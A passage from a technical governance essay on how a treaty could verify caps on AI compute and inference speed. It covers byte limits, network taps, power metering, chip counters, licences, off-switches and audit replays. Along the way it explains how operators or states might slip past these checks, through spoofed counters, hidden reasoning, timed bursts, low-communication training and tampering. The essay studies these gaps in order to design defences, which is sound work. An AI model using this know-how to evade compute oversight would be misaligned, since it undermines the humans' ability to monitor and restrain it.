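The limits would also hinder safety work. AISI warns that tests with small compute budgets underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones. If a treaty slowed testers as much as everyone else, thorough tests would take longer, and testers under pressure to finish might miss abilities that a patient user could find later. Classifiers that check conversations for misuse also have to keep up with the models they monitor.

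Supporters of a high cap reply that most users would never notice it. Keep the Future Human argues that its limits would place requirements on only a few major companies and fairly large clusters. This is convincing for Aguirre's cap, and a per-stream limit of 700 tokens per second would not affect most users either. But a dangerous agent can run at the same speed as a helpful one, so a cap too high to affect most users would not slow most individual dangerous agents. It can restrain only very large groups of agents or unusually fast ones.

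A lower cap with exemptions for hospitals, network defenders and safety researchers would restrain more. The inspector would then have to measure speed and also know what each fast stream was for, which requires the kind of job records that Dean and Larsen propose.

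## Measuring speed from network traffic and electricity

A verifier who isn't allowed to open the chips can still count the bytes entering and leaving a rack, record their timing, and measure the rack's electricity use. These measurements don't reveal the weights or the program. They provide some information about the rack's throughput, but much less about the speed of any one stream.

### From bytes to tokens

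Text takes up very little space. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a token needs two bytes after compression, and that each chip produces roughly 10,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. A rack of 72 chips then sends:

72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes = 1.44 million bytes per second

This is about 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s), which an ordinary home broadband line can carry. The same arithmetic works in reverse:

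delivered tokens per second ≤ permitted bytes per second ÷ bytes per token

If a treaty limits the rack to 1 MB/s, no more than 500,000 tokens per second can leave it. The rack in the example could generate 720,000, so its owner would lose about 30% of the output. Faster chips and better software don't raise this limit, which is an advantage over limiting the number of chips.

The weak point is the number of bytes per token. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calculates the traffic from 256 H100-generation chips that together generate 385,000 tokens per second. Commercial services often send each token in a separate message, labelled with the model, time and conversation. Each message takes about 250 bytes, so the chips send 96 MB/s in total. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology,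 assumes four bytes per token for plain text.

| How the text travels | Bytes per token | Traffic from a rack writing 720,000 tokens per second | Tokens per second that fit into 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 2 | 1.4 MB/s | 500,000 |
| Plain text | 4 | 2.9 MB/s | 250,000 |
| One labelled message per token | 250 | 180 MB/s | 4,000 |

A limit high enough for the labelled format would let through 125 times as much text in the compressed format. The verifier should therefore base the ceiling on a compact format and expect the operator to use something close to it. Predictable text compresses to less than two bytes per token. At one byte per token, 1 MB/s carries a million tokens per second.

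### Text that never leaves the rack

The ceiling covers only what the rack delivers. Suppose a model writes 16,000 tokens of reasoning before each 500-token answer, and the service sends only the answer. A rack running at its full speed of 720,000 tokens per second then delivers about 22,000 tokens per second. Its traffic is 44 kilobytes per second (kB/s), less than 5% of its allowance.

Lowering the limit to 44 kB/s would not help much. The reasoning model could keep running as before, while a rack that answers without hidden reasoning would drop to 3% of its capacity. Agents in the same rack can also exchange messages without using the outside link, so a group of them could spend a day on a research problem and send out a page of results.

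Total traffic also does not show the speed of each stream. A rack that delivers 500,000 tokens per second registers 1 MB/s on the byte counter whether it is serving 5,000 streams at 100 tokens per second or about 330 streams at 1,500.

### What timestamps would add

To tell these two racks apart, the verifier needs to know when each piece of text left and which conversation it belonged to. Then:

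visible speed of a stream = tokens sent ÷ time between the first and the last

If the last word of a 500-token answer leaves five seconds after the first, the stream ran at about 100 tokens per second.

Stock exchanges already use suitable instruments, which copy and timestamp all passing traffic because regulators want complete records of traders who may try to hide their activity. Cankaya reports that the German stock exchange has installed dozens of these devices, and that some commercial models are accurate to a nanosecond or better. This is more than accurate enough to time individual tokens, which are 10 milliseconds apart at 100 tokens per second and 0.67 milliseconds apart at 1,500.

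Monitoring traffic on the data centre's outside link is relatively cheap. For a site with 200,000 chips, Cankaya estimates that the materials would cost $885,000, even if traffic is 100 times higher than expected. That is about 0.01% of the site's cost. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device for this link that timestamps all traffic and stores a short fingerprint of it, so that the operator can later show which declared work produced the traffic.

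A device that records only raw bits can't distinguish a whole answer from a fragment, so to measure speed it has to read enough of each message to identify the conversation. Cankaya expects this to be possible in many data centres, because services usually remove the customer's encryption before the traffic reaches the building. An operator that encrypts traffic inside its own network has to supply the keys later.

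Hidden reasoning also makes a model look slower than it is. At 100 tokens per second, a model that reasons for 16,000 tokens and answers in 500 takes 165 seconds. If the service sends the finished answer in one piece, the verifier can only divide 500 tokens by the 165 seconds since the question arrived, which gives about 3 tokens per second, when the true speed is 33 times as high. Speed measured this way is a lower bound, so it can show that a stream broke a speed limit but not that it complied with one.

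The operator could declare how many hidden tokens the model wrote, but the verifier would need other evidence to check the number. One agent may also work through several connections, and then no single connection shows the agent's overall speed.

A sender can also encode information by varying the gaps between messages. Cankaya suggests a device that adds small delays to erase such signals. The device would have to record arrival times before adding the delays, because the delays would also blur the evidence of speed. Cankaya very roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second might still get through. At two bytes per token, that is about six tokens per second, too few to matter for a throughput cap. Nobody has yet confirmed the estimate on real data-centre traffic.

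### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

A verifier can also stop chips from working together by limiting the traffic between them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace this idea to Kulp and colleagues (2024), who proposed a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to each other but are hard to network with other chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of 128 chips with fast internal links and only enough outside bandwidth for text. They think engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see any code.

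The purpose was to block training, which moves far more data between groups than inference does. For a model of DeepSeek-R1's size, each group would send 1.34 trillion bytes and receive the same amount in each training step. With a step every ten seconds, the total is roughly 270 gigabytes per second (GB/s), almost 190,000 times the 72-chip rack's 1.4 MB/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026, supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI's technical governance team. They rented two servers joined by an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. Each server had two Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. A small program on each server counted the bytes and packets passing between the servers, along with the traffic between the chips inside, and reported every 15 seconds.

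The training tests used an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. In the inference tests, a 70-billion-weight Llama model wrote answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and other models generated images and five-second videos. A final test trained the 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, which needs far less communication because each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps, 500 in this test, before the two servers combine their changes.

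| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | none most of the time, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Image generation | bursts of about 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps than for images |
| Text generation | about 10 kB/s |

One of the paper's graphs shows ordinary training using closer to 1 GB/s, which is still 100,000 times the traffic of text generation. The figures leave out the initial loading of the model, which exceeded the limit.

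They propose one alarm at 1 MB/s and another at 2 gigabytes in an hour. The second is stricter for steady traffic, because 1 MB/s adds up to 3.6 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly total also counts bursts that fall between two readings. Some honest operators might set off the hourly alarm too, because a server that kept up the image test's 700 kB/s for an hour would send 2.5 gigabytes.

Low-communication training cut the run's total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. It still set off the alarm because its bursts of traffic were at least 150 times the limit.

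### An alarm compared with a hard limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also suggest that the network enforce a hard limit of 1 MB/s, which they expect would prevent forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time. The arithmetic supports this for ordinary training, since sending 10 terabytes takes about 83 minutes at 2 GB/s but 116 days at 1 MB/s.

The low-communication run, however, could send its 100 gigabytes in 28 hours, so the hard limit would make it about twenty times slower than ordinary training without a limit. That is a serious slowdown, but well short of the hundredfold slowdown that the researchers give as an example of what a reasonable limit would achieve.

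The hard limit would slow training more for larger models, because the amount of data in each exchange grows with the number of weights. A single exchange for a model of DeepSeek-R1's size would take more than 15 days at 1 MB/s. If the groups of chips exchanged data after every 500 steps of ten seconds each, the limit would slow training about 270-fold. So the limit works best against the very large models that worry treaty drafters most. However, developers can compress the data they exchange, which would weaken the limit for models of every size.

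The right bandwidth limit depends on how many chips share the link. In the test, a limit of 1 MB/s allowed 500 kB/s for each of a server's two chips. The same limit would allow only 14 kB/s per chip in a rack of 72, and the rack would exceed it by serving text at the speed Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume. Serving images within the limit is even harder. The test produced one image every two seconds, which suggests about 1.4 MB per image, so a rack limited to 1 MB/s could deliver less than one image per second.

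An operator could negotiate a higher limit to make room for images, but could then use it to send text instead, and 1.4 megabytes is enough for 700,000 compressed tokens. To limit text output as well, a verifier would have to keep image services on separate racks.

Lucid Computing proposes a much higher limit of 125 MB/s in each direction for a 72-chip rack, averaged over a minute. This limit leaves room for customers who send many images, which could bring incoming traffic to 30 to 60 MB/s. To further hinder training, a router sends each request to a random rack, so racks can't easily pass work to one another, and no rack has enough memory to train a model much larger than today's largest. Lucid Computing estimates that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long.

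That estimate comes from an AI-generated appendix, and the company had not built the design at the time of publication. By the appendix's estimate, a rack would generate about 100,000 tokens per second, but a limit of 125 MB/s would allow 31 million at four bytes each. A limit set to block training can therefore be about 300 times too high to restrain inference. MIRI and the AI Futures Project would see that as an advantage, because they want to leave existing services alone. Supporters of a rate cap would need a second, much lower limit.

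Amodo Design has built a prototype that applies the limit to a single tray, a drawer of chips that slides into a rack. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard its success as further evidence that interconnect limits are practical. Enforcing the limit on a separate card improves on their own software, although an inspector would still have to make sure that nobody had altered the card. Applying the limit to smaller groups of chips makes joint training harder, but a model too large for one tray needs fast links to other trays to run.

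### Weaknesses of the experiment and of the method

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable". It runs on the operator's machines, so the operator controls every step between the cable and the report. A version for rival states would need hardware that both sides can inspect. The program counted traffic only on the main network card and the chips' internal connections. A complete monitor would cover every link, including the networks technicians use to manage the machines, and inspectors would have to look for hidden physical channels.

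An interconnect limit, which restricts traffic leaving a group of chips, cannot stop a group large enough to train a forbidden model alone. According to Cankaya, Google can join more than 9,000 of its chips before any traffic has to leave the group, and an entire frontier training run could take place inside. An interconnect limit therefore works only if the size of each group is also limited.

The method also assumes the usual kind of training, in which every weight changes at every step. Reinforcement learning consists largely of ordinary inference, and some training methods change only a small fraction of the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether their limit would stop either of these. They warn that new methods for training across distant chips might stay below the limit. The limit also doesn't distinguish one model's inference from another's, so it can't show that the operator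 is running an approved model.

The tests also used only four chips, far fewer than a data centre has. Large services spread one model over dozens of chips on many servers, and some of the traffic between those chips may cross the boundary where the verifier wants to limit traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test common techniques for speeding up inference, the small experiments that take up much of a laboratory's computing, or uses outside AI such as weather simulation. They found a wide gap between training and inference, but nobody knows whether it is as wide at a real site.

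The loading problem seems easier to fix. The verifier could permit rare bursts, or have each model pass through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the model is approved before sending it to the rack.

### Electricity

Electricity tells the verifier about work that never leaves the rack, since hidden reasoning uses power like any other computation. It gives a rough ceiling on FLOP/s:

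FLOP/s ≤ (site power ÷ power per chip) × rated FLOP/s per chip

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the server, network and cooling might bring the total to 1,400 watts. At that rate, a site that draws 100 megawatts can run about 71,000 H100s, with a combined rated speed of 7.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits. If the true total per chip is anywhere between 1,200 and 1,700 watts, their combined rated speed is between 5.8 × 10^19 and 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

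Not knowing the chip type or the precision adds a larger error. If the same site held Nvidia's newer B200s, at an assumed 2,000 watts each, it would have 50,000 of them and a rated speed of about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s falls between the two results, so a site with the same meter reading could comply with the cap using one chip and exceed it using the other. Switching from 16 to 8 bits would double either result, going by the H100's ratings in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*.

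An inspector who can enter a site and identify the chips can also count them, and the count gives a better figure for rated FLOP/s than the electricity meter does. The meter is then useful as a check on the count. A site with 50,000 declared H100s should draw no more than about 70 megawatts. If it draws 100 megawatts, the inspector would have to ask what is using the other 30, which is enough for 21,000 more chips.

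The error is worse for the FLOP/s that the chips actually perform. At 15% utilisation, the 71,000 H100s would perform 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40%, which Lucid Computing takes as typical of the best large training runs, they would perform 2.8 × 10^19. Power use isn't proportional to arithmetic, because moving data from memory also takes energy. A chip that does little arithmetic while weights load from memory can still use a good deal of electricity.

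### Energy per token

Estimating the number of tokens from electricity use is harder still. The energy per token is the chip's power divided by the number of tokens it produces per second. The following figures use the theoretical speeds of an H100 and assume a constant draw of 1,400 watts, including the chip's share of the site's other power use.

| What the H100 runs | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
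|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-weight model, large batches | 62,000 | 0.02 |
| 70-billion-weight model, large batches | 7,070 | 0.2 |
| The same model at 15% utilisation | 1,060 | 1.3 |
| The same model, one stream | 48 | 29 |

The most and least efficient cases differ by a factor of about 1,300. A site with 71,000 of these chips could be generating between 3.4 million and 4.4 billion tokens per second with the same electricity use. In practice the range is narrower, because a chip draws less power when its arithmetic units are idle. But even if a chip serving a single stream drew only half as much power, the factor would still be about 650.

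If the verifier knows the model, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from batch size. This complicates verifying limits on speed per stream, because fast streams need small batches, which use more energy per token. A site that switches to very fast streams may generate far fewer tokens without using much less power, and a verifier with only an electricity meter might not notice the change.

New chips also change the conversion rate between energy and tokens, though not always by much. Nvidia's results for DeepSeek-R1 imply 0.15 joules per token for its GB300 chip and 0.14 for its successor, Vera Rubin, so power rose almost in proportion to speed. But the largest gain Nvidia claims between the two generations would more than double the tokens per joule. A verifier would have to measure the rate again for each chip and model.

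### Heat and patterns over time

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so an inspector can check the power meter against the heat removed by the cooling system. To carry away 100 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius, a site needs a flow of about 2.4 tonnes per second. An error of half a degree in the measured warming changes the result by 5%, which is the power used by about 3,600 H100s. Cooling by evaporation makes the calculation harder. Heat measurements can reveal that someone has bypassed the meter, but they don't show what the chips were computing, and they respond too slowly to track individual jobs.

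Second-to-second changes in power use are more informative. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the whole site's power use can rise and fall with them. Power use for inference depends more on how many customers are active. Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to tell apart, as do the batteries that some data centres use to steady their demand on the grid.

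Scher and Thiergart consider it "likely difficult" to classify work from power use if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the verifier. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then run known jobs and use the recorded power patterns as labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), cited by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, classify work from telemetry, the readings that chips and servers record of their own activity. These readings come from the operator's machines, so an inspector has to trust them or check them against independent meters.

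The same calibration could in principle give a rough indication of batch size. A chip that serves one stream leaves its arithmetic units idle and should draw less power than the same chip serving 148 streams. But power use also falls for other reasons, such as having few customers at that hour. A verifier could narrow down the explanations by combining power and traffic measurements. If a rack draws full power but sends out only 44 kB/s, it may be running a model that reasons at length, or it may be training a small model that fits inside the rack. The inspector needs evidence from inside the rack to distinguish between the two.

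## Measuring and limiting speed inside the chip

Chips already record some of the evidence that power and traffic meters can't provide. Nvidia's H100 counts its arithmetic operations, its memory accesses and the data it exchanges with other chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates the readiness of twenty ways to monitor or restrict AI chips. The counters are easy to read, but it is harder to convince a rival state that the readings are true, and harder still to make a chip stop or slow down when it reaches a limit.

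### Counters that chips already have

An operations counter gives the FLOP/s that a chip actually performs, which neither a chip count nor an electricity meter can show. With a memory counter as well, the verifier can estimate the speed of the streams by reversing the earlier formulas for a dense model:

speed per stream ≈ bytes read per second ÷ bytes of weights

number of streams ≈ operations per second ÷ (2 × weights × speed per stream)

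Suppose an H100 runs the 70-billion-weight model from the first section, at one byte per weight. If it reads 3.35 trillion bytes and performs 6.7 trillion operations each second, it is serving one stream at about 48 tokens per second. If it reads at the same rate but performs 670 trillion operations per second, it is serving a hundred streams, each at that speed.

The verifier has to know which model is running. Long conversations, mixture-of-experts models and software that produces several tokens per pass all distort the estimate. The readings also have to come from individual chips, because a total for the whole rack would hide one fast stream among many slow ones.

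Engineers built these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the hardware. The verifier therefore has to trust the operator to pass the readings on unaltered. This approach needs no new hardware. Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined cheat but suitable for domestic rules, where data-centre companies cooperate. If the readings stop arriving, the chip keeps running, so a cautious verifier would count the gap as time at full rated speed.

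### What an hourly total misses

Suppose a treaty adopts Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s and a site has 202,000 H100-equivalents, which gives it a rated speed of twice the cap. At 2 p.m. the site's counters add up to 5.000 × 10^25 operations, and at 3 p.m. to 5.036 × 10^25. The verifier calculates:

average rate = 3.6 × 10^23 operations ÷ 3,600 seconds = 10^20 FLOP/s

The site's hourly mean is exactly at the cap, but it could have run at full speed for half an hour and stood idle for the other half. That would be legal if the treaty limits the hourly mean, but if it limits the rate at every moment, the site would have broken the treaty and the report wouldn't show it.

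For a reporting interval T, a cap L and a top speed M, the longest full-speed burst that fits into one interval is T × L ÷ M. Two bursts can also meet, one at the end of an hour and the other at the start of the next, so:

longest burst that can pass = 2 × T × L ÷ M

For this site, that is an hour at twice the cap. With a model of 100 billion active parameters, the site could generate up to a billion tokens per second during the burst. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that a billion tokens are equivalent to a week of human work.

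| Reporting interval | Longest burst at twice the cap that can pass | Work done in the burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 3,600 person-weeks |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 300 person-weeks |
| 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 person-weeks |

If the verifier received a new total for the past hour every minute, so that the hours overlapped, the longest burst would drop to about half an hour. Shorter intervals would reduce it further, but they also reveal more about the operator's business, such as when customers are active or when a training step ends. To limit this, a chip could keep the detailed readings private and report only the highest 15-second count of the day.

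### Signed reports

The verifier can rely less on the operator by having the chip sign its own readings. This uses confidential computing, in which part of the chip is inaccessible even to the machine's owner.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) distinguishes two features that this requires. With secure boot, the manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key before it starts. The chip holds no secret that an attacker could steal. With remote attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded, so anyone who extracts that key can forge the chip's statements.

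A signed speed report would contain the counter reading, the chip's identity and a random number the verifier has just sent, which proves the report is fresh. The verifier can then time the interval between readings with its own clock. It no longer has to trust the operator's software, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the protection around the signing key.

The H100 already has the basic hardware. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia's early version of confidential computing covered a single server but not several working together, and that Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A year later, Ansari still listed scale as the central limitation and noted that researchers had repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's older version of the technology.

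Signed reports also don't stop the owner from running other software that sends no reports, so the verifier has to account for every hour of every chip and investigate any gaps. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal raises an alarm.

If the cap applies to a whole system, adding up the reports of its chips can count some operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip adds the total it receives to its own, the first chip ends up with a count of 5,000, although the two performed only 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's solution, each chip keeps a list of the chips that contributed to its data, with the highest count it has seen for each, and sends the list along with its results. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30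 megabytes.

This is close to the counting that Aguirre's definitions require, but it doesn't easily account for text from outside the cluster, which may contain the results of computation done elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne would have an auditor check or delay such data, but would let small amounts through. Agents inside and outside the cluster could still cooperate under this exception, because exchanging text takes little data.

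### Licences that run out

A counter can also control the chip, as in offline licensing, where a chip works only while it has an unused licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version for existing chips. The licence is a small signed file that names the chip, carries a serial number to prevent reuse, and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it runs, and halts at zero until it gets another licence.

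Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. If an H100 runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second, the licence lasts 6.8 days and permits up to 5.8 × 10^20 16-bit operations. Clock cycles are easy to count, but they measure how long a chip runs rather than how much work it does, so a chip that serves one stream uses up its licence as fast as one that serves 148.

A rate cap would work better with a licence measured in operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of security researchers, lists other quantities that a chip could meter, including uses of the arithmetic units, memory traffic, traffic between chips and energy. If the regulator issues an H100 one licence for 1.8 × 10^18 operations every hour, the chip can average only about half its rated speed. It can still use up the whole licence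 in the first half hour, and an owner who saves up licences can run it at full speed for longer. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that the owner has used the old licences before issuing new ones.

Keep the Future Human calls this "metered inference". A governor, by default the chip's seller, licenses a set amount of running time, operations or possibly tokens. If each license covers only a small amount, the chip needs new permission almost continuously, and the governor can turn a model off by not renewing the license. Tokens would be the hardest of the three to meter because the chip's arithmetic units only process numbers, so the software that serves the model would have to count the tokens.

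A licensed chip that loses contact keeps running until it has used up its allowance. The chip doesn't need an internet connection. In Petrie's scheme, the owner can send the chip's identity number to the regulator, by e-mail if necessary, and then load the licence onto the chip. Petrie estimated in 2024 that firmware licensing could reach new and already-sold chips within a year, because the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, since the chip accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Physical attacks could still defeat firmware licensing.

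*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a stronger design for new chips. Thousands of small circuits, spread over the chip, each control an essential function such as addition or the routing of data. Each circuit has an allowance of operations that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. The circuit blocks its function while the allowance is zero. To get more allowance, it generates a random number and must receive a signed licence for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic next to them. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

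The circuits stop the chip by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip. An honest owner could therefore lose service through no fault of their own, so Petrie would make licences last for days and prepare other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would stop permanently.

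### Holding a chip below a set speed

A speed limit has to hold at every moment, whereas a licence limits how much a chip can compute before it needs permission again. *Keep the Future Human* suggests enforcing a speed limit by listing the other chips that each chip may connect to, or by "more sophisticated means".

The list limits speed by preventing chips from sharing a model. An H100 that may not connect to other chips can run the 70-billion-weight model at only 48 tokens per second, compared with 234 on 26 chips. But a single H100 can run a model with 8 billion weights at about 420 tokens per second, and a wafer-sized Cerebras processor is much faster. The list would have to be different for each kind of chip, and it would restrict large models far more than small ones.

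Lowering memory bandwidth is more direct. To hold the 70-billion-weight model to 7 tokens per second, a governor would have to limit an H100 to 490 billion bytes per second, about 15% of what it can read. The 8-billion-weight model could still reach 61 tokens per second. Total output would also fall, because the chip would have to process about 1,010 conversations at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, and their records would hardly fit in the remaining memory.

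Slowing the arithmetic has almost the opposite effect. At half the arithmetic rate, the H100's total output with the large model falls from 7,070 to about 3,500 tokens per second, but a single stream still runs at 48 tokens per second. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its computing performance. If only the arithmetic slowed down, the chip could still generate up to 70 tokens per second in total, enough for one stream to run at full speed. A governor therefore has to restrict memory to limit the speed of each stream, and arithmetic to limit total throughput.

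Operators can already lower a chip's clock rate in software. A governor would also have to prevent them from raising it again, which requires at least locked firmware. Designers also have to choose a default speed for when the chip loses contact. Petrie and Aarne discuss a guaranteed minimum that no outside party could revoke, but warn that the control is of little use if the minimum is too high, and the guarantee is of little use if it is too low. Ansari rates built-in limits on which chips may connect among the least ready mechanisms, calling them speculative.

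### A separate processor to watch the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the counting and control in a second, simpler processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing this "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world and sealing both in a protective enclosure. Data and instructions pass through the processor, so it can sign reports about them, and its owner can also set it to enforce rules. If someone opens the enclosure, the system wipes its secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

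The parties could change the rules later if enough of them signed the update. A cap could therefore start as a reporting requirement and become a hard limit without new hardware. The processor could also check the AI chip's reported results by repeating a random sample of its calculations. Petrie and Aarne think the processor should ideally keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100.

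They favour building the processor into the network card, because data centres can replace the card without replacing the chip. They estimate that this could be ready in two to four years if it proves easy to fit, and that a serious project would cost $10 million to $100 million. Building the system into the AI chips themselves would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, including the time for new chips to displace old ones in frontier development. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

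The prototypes are far less advanced than the designs. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power use in fine detail from outside the chip. Petrie's embedded off-switch is still only a design. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research, partly because it lacks working prototypes. *Keep the Future Human* says existing chips are good enough for a first version. That may be true of firmware licences for companies under domestic law, but a treaty between rivals needs much stronger protection.

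### When the owner is a state

A government that owns a chip can take it to a laboratory and spend years trying to defeat its protections. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably break even the best enclosures available today, although it is hard to estimate the cost per chip. When they wrote, only four products held the highest rating in the American security standard for such devices, and all four protect small cryptographic processors, not AI chips that give off more than a kilowatt of heat. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states.

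How much this matters depends on whether the state wants to avoid detection, a distinction O'Gara and colleagues draw between attackers. A state that wants to cheat while remaining in a treaty has to avoid detection, so a seal that shows tampering may be enough. Broken seals don't matter to a state that openly leaves the treaty, so only a chip that destroys itself would restrain it.

Spot checks make large-scale secret tampering risky. If a state has altered a share f of its chips and inspectors examine n at random, then:

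chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a state has altered 10,000 of a million chips. Inspectors who examine 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the state has altered only 1,000, the chance falls to 26%. This assumes that inspectors recognise tampering when they see it, which isn't certain. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers reportedly broke some Cold War seals.

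The other difficulty is that neither side trusts chips the other designed. An American verifier would have to doubt the counters in a Chinese chip, and China would worry that an American chip's signing hardware is also used to spy on its owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems of on-chip verification.

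A guarantee processor reduces the number of parts that both sides have to trust. Its design can be public, and inspectors can take samples apart and compare them with the published plans. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. The AI chip itself can stay closed to inspection, and nobody has to trust it, as long as all data passes through the guarantee processor.

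Measurements outside the chip provide a further check. If the counters show little work while the rack draws full power, either a reading is wrong or the chips are doing something that needs explaining. Baker and colleagues note that network taps and power sensors can be added to existing chips, whereas insecure chips may need replacing. But they expect both kinds of device to remain open to circumvention until after substantial further research. Scher and Thiergart would rely more on inspectors in the meantime. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

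### Who controls the switch

Even a perfectly secure off-switch gives power to whoever issues the licences. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, because many states would not accept another country's control over their computing. China has already objected to much less than remote disabling. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

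Sharing the keys would reduce the danger. *Keep the Future Human* suggests that a chip could require signatures from a minimum number of governors, so that no single governor controls it. But if the United States and China both had to sign every licence, either could stop the other's chips by refusing. If either signature were enough, each could license its own chips without limit. A larger group of countries could require a majority, but both powers would have to accept being outvoted. Counters that only report measurements avoid this problem, so states might accept them sooner than any device that can slow or stop a chip.

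## Checking that no extra computation was done

Counters, sealed processors and licences all require someone to trust a chip. The alternative is to trust none of the chips and check the records of their work against the traffic they produced. For a speed limit, the verifier needs evidence that the chips did the declared work and nothing more. An operator who truthfully reports 300,000 tokens per second still breaks a limit of 400,000 if the same chips generate another 200,000 unreported tokens per second.

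### From the network tap to the audit room

The most complete design comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper published by MIRI. He assumes that the two sides are rival states with the best hackers in the world. He wants a system that fits existing chips, uses parts already on the market and costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It works as follows:

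1. The operator groups its chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred, which can communicate with the outside world only through monitored links. A network tap on each link copies everything that passes, including questions, answers, files and maintenance sessions.
2. The tap turns each group of data packets into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. The verifier receives only the hashes and can't work out the text from them.
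3. The operator gets the same hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap isn't leaking anything else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest that matches the hashes to jobs.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an isolated audit room in the operator's building. The operator has to hand over the original data to the audit room. It can't rewrite the data at this point, because the verifier already holds the hashes.
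5. At least three small computer clusters in the room check the data against the hashes and run the job again. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last.
6. The clusters compare their results. If they agree, the room releases a minimal report, such as a list of the hashes it checked.

Customers' conversations and the model's weights never leave the building. A cluster can also borrow fast, untrusted AI chips, as long as they don't have access to the answer the operator claimed. The chips then have to do the calculation to get the right answer.

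If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the replay gives a different answer, the parties have to find out whether the cause is cheating or a fault. If the clusters disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

This is still a design, though some of the parts exist, and Cankaya asks readers to find its mistakes. Amodo is comparing tap technologies and testing whether a simple optical splitter can copy the traffic on the much faster links between chips. If it can't, taps may be practical only on a pod's outside link.

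### How many false jobs a sample can catch

Replaying every job would roughly double the computing bill, so the verifier checks a random sample. The formula for spot checks on altered chips works here too, with s as the share of jobs checked and k as the number of false ones:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With one job in a thousand checked, the chances are:

| False jobs | Chance of catching at least one |
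|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

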